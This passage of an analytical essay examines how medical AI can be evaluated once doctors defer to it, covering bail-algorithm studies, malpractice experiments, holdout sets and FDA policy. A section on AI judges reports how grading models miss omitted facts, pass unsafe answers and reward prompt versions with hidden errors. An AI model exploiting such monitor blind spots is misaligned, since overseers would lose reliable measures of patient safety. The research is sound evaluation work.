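The definition of a disease can also change. Fosset and colleagues recount that the usual definition of sepsis relied on signs of inflammation until 2016, when new international guidelines required organ failure. Suppose doctors had recognised 80% of cases under the older definition, catching 90% of the patients with organ failure and 65% of those with milder cases. An AI that catches 85% of cases under the new definition seems to beat the doctors' 80%, but it should be compared with their 90%, because the new definition excludes the milder cases.

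To recalculate the baseline under the new definition, a hospital would need the individual cases and the doctors' answers, not just the 80% figure. If it had kept the original images, it could also ask its current doctors to read them without AI, though the patients and scanners would still be those of the earlier period.

Archives of software tasks go out of date even faster. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* describes METR's collection of timed tasks as a good source of older human data, but warns that many no longer resemble the work programmers do and that AI can now complete them alone. According to *WeirdML time horizons*, METR allowed the people attempting one group of tasks to use language models, so some of the human times were never unaided. The WeirdML analysis needed times for AI researchers working without AI, so it used language models to predict them, and it acknowledges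 having no ground truth to check the predictions against.

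## Showing that a professional was right to depart from AI

Premise 5 is that without independent judgments, nobody can show that a professional who departed from the AI's recommendation was right. "Right" can mean several things. Suppose an AI flags a spot on a lung scan as a probable cancer, but the doctor thinks it is a scar from an old operation and does not order a biopsy.

| Claim about the departure | In the lung example | Proof needed |
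|---|---|---|
| It turned out well | The patient did not have cancer | A biopsy, or later scans on which the spot has not changed |
| It was reasonable on the evidence available | The doctor had good grounds for thinking the spot was a scar | A record of what the doctor knew, and evidence that such grounds are reliable |
| Departures of this kind do better than compliance | Patients with old scars do better when doctors overrule the AI's flags | Results for many similar patients, some of whose doctors followed the AI and some of whose did not |

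A reasonable departure from the AI's advice can turn out badly. If one in 50 such spots is cancer, a careful doctor who dismisses them will sometimes miss a cancer. A doctor who ignored the AI's flag because the clinic was about to close might still be right by luck.

Whether a departure was reasonable often depends on how similar departures have turned out. For example, a patient's old scar is a good reason for a radiologist to overrule the AI's tumour finding only if the AI often mistakes scars for tumours. Other reasons, such as discovering that the AI analysed another patient's scan, don't depend on past outcomes.

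### Who is right when the doctor and the AI disagree

In the 1,000-case example, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and the physician, who reads each case without seeing the AI's answer, is wrong 15% of the time. The physician is right in 85 of their 220 disagreements, or 39%, so if all we know is that the two disagreed, the AI is more likely to be right.

In another group of patients, perhaps those with old scars, the AI might be wrong 40% of the time and the physician still wrong 15% of the time. Among 1,000 such patients, only the physician is right in 340 cases (0.40 × 0.85 × 1,000), and only the AI is right in 90 (0.60 × 0.15 × 1,000). The physician is now right in 79% of disagreements.

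If *a* is the AI's error rate and *p* the physician's, and their errors are independent, the physician's share of correct answers in disagreements is:

*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*]

This exceeds one half whenever *a* is larger than *p*. The result therefore depends on whether the AI does worse than the doctor on this type of patient, which the AI's overall accuracy does not show. Berz similarly argues in the context of negligence law that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor on a particular patient.

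The 39% figure also combines two different kinds of departure. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and each error rate is the same for ill and healthy patients.

| Departure | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finds nothing, but the doctor suspects disease | 8.5 | 121.5 | 7% |
| The AI flags disease, but the doctor dismisses it | 76.5 | 13.5 | 85% |

Dismissing the AI's flags may do more harm than raising extra suspicions, even though it looks much safer. Suppose that missing the disease is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. The dismissals are usually right and avoid 76.5 unnecessary tests, but they miss 13.5 cases of disease, which is as bad as 270 unnecessary tests, so they do worse than following the AI. The doctor's extra suspicions are usually wrong and cause 121.5 unnecessary tests, but they catch 8.5 cases, which is as good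 as avoiding 170 unnecessary tests, so they do better than following the AI.

### Finding the exceptions in hospital records

A doctor may suspect that the AI does badly on patients with scars, but one case can't confirm it. If doctors are right in 79% of their departures from the AI in this group, a hospital needs about 23 departures with known answers to have an 80% chance of showing that they are right more often than not. Collecting that many takes longer when doctors defer to the AI more often.

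| Deference rate | Departures per 1,000 patients in the group | Patients in the group needed for 23 departures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 430 | 53 |
| 80% | 86 | 270 |
| 95% | 22 | 1,070 |
| 99% | 4 | 5,350 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

If one patient in 50 belongs to the group, a hospital with 99% deference would have to see almost 270,000 patients, compared with fewer than 3,000 without deference. The hospital also has to know which group to examine, because some groups will look like exceptions by chance if it searches through hundreds.

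The table assumes that doctors defer to the AI regardless of the case. If they defer on easy cases and depart when something looks wrong, even a few departures could be informative. Some evidence suggests that professionals can do this. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline using an algorithm's risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score shown was an incorrect estimate of risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

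### The missing counterfactual

It is hard to prove that even a single departure from an AI's treatment recommendation turned out better than following it would have. Suppose an AI recommends surgery, the doctor prescribes drugs instead, and the patient recovers. The patient might have recovered after surgery too, perhaps sooner. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, the result of the option not taken, for an individual patient. Diagnosis is easier in this respect because whether a patient has a tumour does not depend on what the doctor decides.

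A hospital can estimate how patients would have done on a different treatment by comparing them with similar patients who received it. This requires overlap, meaning that doctors sometimes choose each treatment for each type of patient. Suppose doctors operate on every fit patient, as the AI advises, but give one in five frail patients drugs instead of surgery. The hospital can compare the two treatments for frail patients, but it can't tell from its records how fit patients would have done on drugs. Without overlap, the hospital can also miss a self-fulfilling prediction.

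Even when doctors sometimes depart from the AI, they may do so too rarely for a hospital to compare the results. Suppose 60% of patients recover with the treatment the AI recommends and 70% with the alternative, and that doctors' choices are unrelated to how ill the patients are. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a hospital needs about 700 patients if doctors depart from the AI half the time, 3,500 if they depart 5% of the time, and nearly 17,000 if they depart 1% of the time. In practice, doctors' choices are rarely random. If they prescribe the alternative mostly to patients who are already improving, it will look better than it is.

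Randomised trials can provide the comparison when a hospital's records can't. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* used eight randomised trials to estimate how much anticoagulants, drugs that prevent strokes, benefit different kinds of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It then checked whether those differences justified doctors' departures from guidelines on prescribing the drugs. Most of the time they did not, and the paper estimated that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes. Some doctors may have had good reasons that the trials did not measure. The guidelines were not AI, but the same method could test departures from an AI that recommends treatments already compared in trials.

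American bail hearings offer a more direct test of departures from an algorithm. Judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. If the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem by using data from a large city where cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance. Some judges release many more defendants than others. From how misconduct differs between stricter and more lenient judges, the paper estimates how all defendants below a given risk score would have behaved if released. It then compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the paper compares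 the outcome with that of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Pooled results can therefore help show which reasons for departing from an algorithm are good.

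The comparison required known outcomes, and judges who often departed from the algorithm and differed from one another. It did not require judges to decide without seeing the algorithm's recommendation, so Premise 5 is wrong that independent judgments are essential to this kind of proof. But the researchers could not have made the comparison if every judge had followed the recommendations.

Other studies give reason to doubt most departures, though not all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people typically misjudge when to diverge from an algorithm. In college advising, by contrast, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive evidence that students did better because advisors used their own discretion alongside an algorithm.

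### Defending a departure in court

A patient who sues a doctor for departing from an AI's advice generally has to prove that the departure was unreasonable and caused the harm, so the doctor does not strictly have to prove that it was right. This weakens premise 5 as a legal argument, because missing evidence can hurt the patient's case too.

Berz argues that once following a validated system has become normal practice in England, a doctor who departs from it will in practice have to justify the decision by pointing to something about the patient or to a recognised limitation of the tool. A doctor can describe an unusual patient without any statistics. But someone has to discover a limitation before the doctor can cite it, and a hospital where nearly everyone follows the system may have too few departures to reveal one.

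Courts rely on expert witnesses to explain what a competent doctor would have done. In the United States, each side usually hires its own experts and a jury decides between them. German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinion is often decisive. An expert who has read scans with AI for ten years can say what doctors do when the AI marks a spot, but may not know what a competent doctor would have noticed without the mark. If the AI's output is in the case file and the expert sees it, the expert's agreement with it adds little independent evidence.

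Departing from AI is harder to defend when following it is the custom. Under *Bolam*, a doctor needs the support of a responsible body of medical opinion, which may not exist if almost everyone follows the AI. Berz notes that if custom alone set the standard, doctors who innovated would risk liability even when the innovation was better on average, while those who followed custom would be safe. To challenge the custom under *Bolitho*, the doctor would need evidence that following the AI was illogical for the kind of patient being treated.

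*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) tested how people judge these decisions. The study asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to consider a lawsuit over chemotherapy that had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. The German physicians stood in for court-appointed experts. Each participant read one version, in which the doctor gave a standard or nonstandard dose, either following or going against an AI's advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

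| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The AI's agreement raised Americans' ratings by 0.42 points for either dose. German physicians gave the doctor lower ratings for ignoring the AI mainly when the doctor also departed from standard care. When the doctor chose the standard dose, the AI's disagreement made no statistically significant difference to their ratings. A doctor who rejects unusual AI advice in favour of ordinary care therefore has some protection, but would lose it if following the AI became the standard of care.

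These were short written descriptions of one case, and the physicians came from academic hospitals and may have lacked the experience of real court experts. All the average ratings were above the middle of the scale, so participants did not generally regard departures as unreasonable.

### What mock jurors decided

The mock-jury experiments mentioned earlier tested departures from AI that ended in harm to the patient. Michael Bernstein and colleagues recruited more than 1,300 participants and published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

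Bettelheim reports that when a radiologist missed something the AI had flagged, participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein says a radiologist who misses something the AI correctly found could be worse off in court than one who misses it with no AI involved.

Fewer participants sided with the patient when they were told the AI's error rate, which is sensible. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for bleeding and only 20 of the patients have a bleed. A radiologist who dismissed a flag without looking at the scan would be right 80% of the time. That would be poor practice, but the 80% success rate shows that a flag alone is weak evidence that a competent radiologist would have seen a bleed.

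A defence lawyer can use this argument only if someone has measured the AI's error rate properly. In the 1,000-case example with 80% deference, the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, but doctors' records contradict it in only 4.4%. A jury given the 4.4% figure would think the AI makes less than half as many errors as it does.

The AI was right in both of Bernstein's cases, so the experiments do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who was right to depart from it. Such a doctor would rarely be in court, because the patient would usually have no injury to sue over. The results are better evidence of what a doctor risks by disagreeing with the AI.

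Jurors are also prone to hindsight bias because they know how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it. If an AI marked the abnormality on the original scan, jurors will probably find the miss even harder to excuse, because the doctor was shown the spot at the time.

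### Why lawsuits give a misleading record

Harmful departures from AI can lead to lawsuits, but good ones often leave little record. An insurer that learned only from lawsuits could therefore conclude that professionals should follow the AI even with patients for whom departing is usually right.

Suppose doctors depart from the AI in 1,000 cases in the group where they are right 79% of the time. They are wrong in 210 cases, and if one in 20 of those errors leads to a lawsuit, the insurer faces about ten lawsuits. If the doctors had followed the AI instead, they would have been wrong in 790 cases. But if only one in 200 of those errors led to a lawsuit, because the doctor had done what the AI advised, the insurer would face about four lawsuits, despite almost four times as many errors.

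The lawsuit rates are invented, but there is some evidence that following an algorithm offers this kind of protection. Albright, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the explanation that a mistake does less harm to a judge who can share the blame with the algorithm.

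Hospitals could gather better evidence on whether doctors were right to depart from AI by recording every departure, the doctor's reason for it and what happened to the patient. They would need to keep the records until the outcome was clear. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a cancer that the AI or the doctor missed may take two years to appear.

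Poor records can also count against a hospital in court. Berz cites an English case in which the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements. A judge might similarly distrust a hospital that had deleted the AI's output or never recorded why the doctor rejected it.

### Departures that can be vindicated

Taken literally, premise 5 is false. If the AI clears a scan but the doctor orders a biopsy anyway and the pathologist finds cancer, that one case proves the doctor was right to depart from the AI, even if every other doctor in the country had followed it. When a doctor dismisses an AI's flag, later scans can often show whether the doctor was right, though this takes longer.

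Equitable Growth, a US economic research organisation, made a related objection to Froomkin and colleagues' argument, saying that diagnoses sort patients into categories that humans have defined, so human doctors have to assess afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. This objection is good when the doctors have new evidence, such as a biopsy, but weaker when they only look again at the same image with the AI's answer beside it.

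Following patients for long enough can also reveal a group that the AI often misdiagnoses, even if no doctor departs from its advice. But the hospital would still need to know how often doctors misdiagnose such patients before concluding that doctors should overrule the AI.

When no later evidence is available, or the question is whether a decision was reasonable, a court can ask experts to judge the case blind. Ten radiologists could read the disputed scan mixed in with other scans, without the AI's marks and without knowing what happened to the patient. If six of them also missed the bleed, it would be hard to call the original radiologist careless. But if the ten have become so used to AI that they miss bleeds a radiologist practised at reading unaided would have caught, the panel will excuse errors it should not.

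## How much independent judgment would be enough

Premise 3 is that later models need independent judgments and that nothing else can replace them. Outcomes such as interval cancers can replace some of those judgments, but not all. The premise would still matter much less if a small, deliberate supply were enough, because doctors could then defer to AI in ordinary practice while a few of them read a sample of cases blind.

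The number of independent human judgments needed depends on whether they will serve as training labels, a reference standard or a human baseline. Testing a model usually takes far fewer cases than training one.

### Measuring an error rate

Suppose a hospital picks cases at random and finds out the right answer to each. To estimate an AI's error rate *e* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, it needs about this many cases:

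1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *m*²

Measuring an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes 1,825 independent readings. At five minutes each, one radiologist could do them in about 150 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. The number needed barely depends on how many patients the AI serves, so a national screening programme needs about as many readings as a large hospital to measure its average error rate. The random quarterly checks of the Google retinal system in Tamil Nadu covered less than 1% of the people it screened.

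A similar calculation applies to rare, dangerous misses. If the hospital checks 3,000 random cases and finds no such misses, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of finding none.

Both figures assume the check is always right. A radiologist who errs on 15% of cases, independently of the AI, will disagree with it on 18.5%, mostly because of the radiologist's own mistakes. A hospital that knows the radiologist's error rate can correct for this, but it then needs about 11,800 readings for the same precision.

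Using several readers per case makes the result depend less on knowing exactly how accurate they are. A majority of three independent readers is wrong only if at least two of them err, which happens in about 6% of cases (3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³). The hospital then needs about 4,700 cases, which is still 14,000 readings, so the panel saves no labour. But if the readers really err 17% of the time instead of 15%, and the AI's true error rate is 5%, the hospital would estimate that rate at 7.6% with a single reader and 6.7% with the panel.

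The 6% figure also assumes that the readers err independently. The three retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues each missed between 18% and 26% of the diseased images. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would have caught 86% to 89% of those images, and it did catch 88%. This match doesn't rule out shared errors, because the correct answers came from a discussion among the same three specialists, so a sign that all of them overlooked would not have counted as an error.

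### Rare groups and unsuspected errors

An average error rate can hide a serious fault. In the earlier example of an AI that misses a certain early tumour, 1 patient in 50 has the tumour, so 1,825 random readings would include about 36 cases. That is probably enough to show that the AI misses nearly all of them, but very few for training a better model. To measure a 5% error rate among patients with the tumour to within one percentage point, the hospital would need more than 91,000 random readings.

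If the hospital can identify a group in advance, such as patients over 80, it can draw 1,825 cases directly from that group. It can't do this for early tumours, because finding them is the reader's task. Screening has the same difficulty. In the MASAI trial, doctors found about seven or eight cancers per 1,000 women. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within five points requires about 246 cancers, which at that rate means screening more than 30,000 women.

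A hospital might save its readers' time by sending them only the cases on which the AI is unsure. This works well for finding errors in those cases, but the readers will never see a tumour that the AI confidently calls harmless. Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly point out that AI models grading other models' work cannot refer a failure for review if they do not recognise it. Random sampling avoids this problem because every case has a known chance of selection, regardless of how the AI or the hospital has assessed it.

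Random sampling is slow to find very rare problems. If a fault affects 1 patient in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 readings for a 95% chance of including at least one such patient. It needs about 9,150 for the same chance of including at least five, which someone might begin to recognise as a pattern. Hospitals that use the same version of the AI could reach these numbers sooner by pooling their readings.

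### Holdout sets

Blind second readings can provide independent diagnoses without withholding AI from any patient. They are not enough when a prediction changes the treatment, because the treatment then changes the outcome that the next model will learn from. A holdout set, a group of patients treated without the prediction, deals with that problem.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) describe a holdout set of randomly selected patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Doctors treat these patients according to the best practice available without a score. Developers train the next model on these patients' records and use it for everyone outside the next holdout set. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because the score may have been the reason they were left untreated.

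The best size balances harm to the patients held out against benefit to later patients. If *N* is the total number of patients and *n* the number held out, then:

total harm = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

Here *k*₁ is the average harm to a patient treated without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average harm to a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people. A larger holdout set leaves more patients without a score, at an average harm of *k*₁ each, but lowers *k*₂ for everyone else.

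Suppose there are 100,000 patients, and going without a score causes 10 more bad outcomes per 1,000 patients than a perfect score would. A model trained on 10,000 patients causes one extra bad outcome per 1,000, and this number halves each time the training set doubles.

| Patients held out | Extra bad outcomes among them | Extra bad outcomes among later patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 490 | 510 |
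| 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 15 | 415 |

The best holdout size in this example is 10,000 patients, or 10% of the population. With four times as many patients it would be 20,000, or 5%, because the best size grows with the square root of the population. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find the same pattern for models whose squared error falls in proportion to the amount of training data. Larger health services can therefore hold out a smaller share of their patients.

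Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors give it mainly to women at high risk, and a score called ASPRE helps identify them. If developers retrained ASPRE on data from women who had taken aspirin because of their scores, the new version would underestimate the risk to similar women.

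Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that is updated every five years, so each version covers about 400,000 pregnancies. Measuring harm by cases of pre-eclampsia, they estimate the best holdout set at 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A second method that makes fewer assumptions gives 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years is almost the same, 8,172 with the first method and 8,164 with the second, so a moderate error in the size would do little harm. They advise erring slightly on the large side, because harm can rise faster when the set is too small.

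These numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to practice. The original patients' data were not public, so the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with training. The paper is also inconsistent about aspirin, because 63% is the share of risk that remains after treatment in the text but the share removed in the formula.

The paper also proves, more generally, that if the true risks keep changing and an accurate score helps patients, the total harm from never updating the model, or from retraining it on data it has influenced, grows at least in proportion to the population. With well-chosen holdout sets, the harm grows more slowly. The proof assumes that going without a score does only limited harm. Where that is false, the ethical objections to large control groups apply to holdout sets too.

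Asking for volunteers would ease those objections. But *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that volunteers may be unrepresentative, so a model trained on their data could give everyone else inaccurate scores. Doctors can also undermine a holdout set by applying what they have learned from other patients' scores to the held-out patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors treat only held-out patients, where that is ethical.

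Where patients can safely go without the AI, a single holdout set provides training data, outcomes for testing a new model, and evidence of how patients fare when doctors work without the AI.

### Paying experts to read blind

AI companies could simply pay doctors for independent judgments, as Google did when it hired 54 of them to grade retinal photographs. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that the market would sustain this once machines do most of the diagnosing. They list four conditions, starting with the most plausible:

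1. Companies earn enough to keep a significant number of doctors on staff, although years may pass before new equipment requires new labels. An MRI scanner lasts more than 11 years on average.
2. Companies find a way to train these doctors when patients and hospitals prefer the machine's diagnosis.
3. People drawn to medicine find the work fulfilling enough to choose it over treating patients.
4. The doctors who choose it are as good as those who label data today and, in time, as experienced.

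Froomkin and colleagues argue that all four would have to be likely enough to stake public health on. For the fourth, they cite a study in which robotic surgery left trainees with so little to do that only a minority became competent.

The first condition is easier to meet than they suggest, at least for testing. A company that tests its model every year has regular work for its readers, even if it needs a new training set only once a decade. The 14,000 readings by a panel of three would take about 1,170 hours a year, less than one full-time job and a small expense for a company with a widely used product.

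The low cost makes the second condition harder to meet, because three readers who share less than one full-time job will not become experts, or stay experts, through that work alone. The panel depends on skill that its members acquire elsewhere, by reading scans in clinics or in training. While such doctors exist, paid panels can supply labels, a reference standard and a baseline. If clinics stop producing them, companies would have to pay for years of practice as well as the readings.

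### Several AIs checking one another

Froomkin and colleagues also discuss using different AIs as checks. One version would divide patients into separate databases, train a different AI on each, and have the AIs exchange their best ideas from time to time. Froomkin and colleagues think this is a poor solution because each AI would learn from less data and might give worse care.

They prefer AIs that learn from the same full database but differ in their programming or training. Weather forecasters do something similar when they combine several hurricane models. The obstacles are mostly economic and legal. A medical AI is expensive to build but cheap to use for each additional patient, which favours a single large supplier. Companies also guard their data, so lawmakers might have to make them license it to competitors. And if one AI is consistently the best, malpractice law could push every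 hospital to use it.

Even AIs from many suppliers may share errors. Suppose three AIs each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on 2.8% of cases. If half of each AI's errors fall on cases that all three get wrong, the majority will be wrong on 5.8%, and in most of those cases all three will agree.

Abou Mrad and colleagues used panels of different AI models to grade answers from a system that supports decisions about children's care. The panels agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did, and the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

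Several AIs can catch mistakes that only one of them makes, and their joint answers may make better training labels than any single AI's. But those answers can't serve as a reference standard on their own, because the AIs may all make the same error. They also can't show how well doctors would do without AI.

### AI judges

Clinicians can't review notes as fast as AI writes them, so companies increasingly use AI judges, which are models that grade another AI's output against written criteria. In the best case, clinicians grade a modest number of notes, and developers use those grades to set up a judge that can grade thousands more.

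Evidence that Abou Mrad and colleagues collected in November 2026 shows where this fails. Across eight designs, AI judges were good at detecting added or altered facts in a note. When a fact was missing, such as an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, they could tell the shortened note from the complete one little better than chance. Detection partly recovered when the judge compared each fact in the transcript with the note, so some of the weakness comes from how developers set up the task.

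In the evaluation of children's care, AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded scale of safety. But when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A judge's results can also depend heavily on its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, the judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one set of instructions and 79.0% under another, with nothing else changed.

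These failures do more damage when developers use the judge's scores to improve a product. If they try many versions and keep the one with the highest score, they will tend to select versions with errors the judge misses. In one study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to the judge, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. When a judge from a different model family was used, the measured reduction in overconfidence was only 13.1 points.

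A small number of human checks can make an AI judge much more useful. Suppose a judge flags 5,000 of 100,000 clinical notes as unsafe, and clinicians find from a random sample that half of the flagged notes are unsafe. They also check 1,000 random notes that the judge passed and find 10 unsafe ones. The hospital can then estimate that there are 2,500 unsafe notes among those flagged and 950 among the rest, so the judge catches about 72% of all unsafe notes. Without the second sample, the hospital couldn't estimate how many unsafe notes the judge missed.

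AI judges can thus extend a limited supply of human judgment, but they can't provide a human baseline, and someone still has to measure what they miss. They can also supply training labels, but Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective comparison that isolated the effect of training a clinical model on a judge's labels instead of clinicians' labels, using clinical measures independent of the judge. Of 49 health care studies that used AI judges, 13 had no expert check, and the rest typically used three experts.

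### AI labels with selective physician review

Another way to reduce human labelling is to have AI draft the labels and physicians check only the most doubtful ones. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) tried this on MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether language models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. The test's creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and a program to calculate the score. Some of the resulting labels were plainly wrong. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused albumin, a blood protein, with haemoglobin.

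The researchers had five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate each score without seeing the original label. They generally accepted a new label if at least four copies agreed, which gave them labels for 887 of the 1,047 test cases. In 286 of these, the new label differed materially from the old one or indicated that nobody could calculate the score from the note. On this evidence, at least 27% of the test's labels were probably wrong.

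Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, one physician per case, without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original label in 10. Testing against the original labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

The new labels mattered for training too. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original labels and another on the new ones. Accuracy on the physicians' 50 cases rose from 28% to 38.4% with the original labels and to 51.9% with the new ones. Physicians had not reviewed the new training labels individually, so in this instance AI produced better training data with very little human work.

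The task suited the method because a risk score follows published rules and usually has one correct value. Deciding whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour is harder. The researchers also can't estimate the new labels' overall accuracy from the 50 cases, because they chose those cases for being disputed. Physicians did not review the other 601 cases, where the old and new labels agreed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that five copies of one model could all misread a scoring rule in the same way. If physicians checked a random 60 of the 601 cases and found no errors, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 601 labels were wrong.

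Selective review works well for improving training labels and correcting a flawed test. It produces a trustworthy reference standard only if physicians also check a random sample of the undisputed labels. The physicians' blind answers could also have served as a human baseline, but the project used them as the correct answers, so it had no separate answer key to score them against.

### Records of who made each judgment

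Older human judgments remain useful only if developers can identify them. A provenance record kept with each label shows whether the label came from a person, an AI or both. In the earlier example of a hospital archive that gradually fills with wrong labels for an early tumour, these records would let developers train only on the older labels or give them more weight.

The record has to be fairly detailed, because the term "AI-assisted" would cover both a doctor who wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and one who signed the AI's draft unread. A more useful record would include what the doctor had seen at the time and the doctor's first answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting the source of each training label, the reviewer's qualifications and whether the reviewer was blinded. They also advise hospitals to ask vendors where their labels came from.

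Old labels are also useful for testing, but only if the model has not already learned from them. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites an experiment in which subtle changes to HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, lowered the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%. This suggests that the models had been fitted too closely to the original problems. Keeping a test set secret is not enough to preserve it because, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, it stops being independent once developers use its results to decide what to change.

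Provenance records take little effort to keep and are worth starting early, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards. They protect existing labels and can keep a reference standard usable for as long as the equipment and definitions stay the same, but they can't produce a judgment about a new kind of scan or update an old human baseline.

### What regulators ask for

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed rule, and the law firm Covington wrote in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

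Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the experts who decide the correct answers in a test should be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. The same expectation would apply to a language model acting as the expert. In earlier guidance on planned updates to AI devices, the FDA already asks companies to justify their reference standard and keep test data separate, but Abou Mrad and colleagues note that the guidance sets no accuracy thresholds for AI judges.

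A reviewer can be independent of a company without being independent of its AI. An outside radiologist with no financial interest can still repeat the AI's mistakes after seeing its answer. The discussion paper's methods include review by blinded or unblinded clinicians. If "unblinded" means they see the AI's answer before forming their own, the review could suffer from incorporation bias even if every reviewer is independent of the company.

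The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating the original tests, watching for changes in performance and having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, favours this exchange because a study before launch tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. This argument is reasonable if the clinicians review randomly chosen cases blind. If the monitoring relied on how often doctors override the device, the device would look safer as doctors deferred to it more.

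The paper asks how many cases a clinical study should include, and suggests comparing a device's open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Most physicians in the AMA's survey already use AI at work. Unless the FDA specifies that the median clinician works without AI, the second comparison will increasingly be between one AI and doctors who use another, or the same one.
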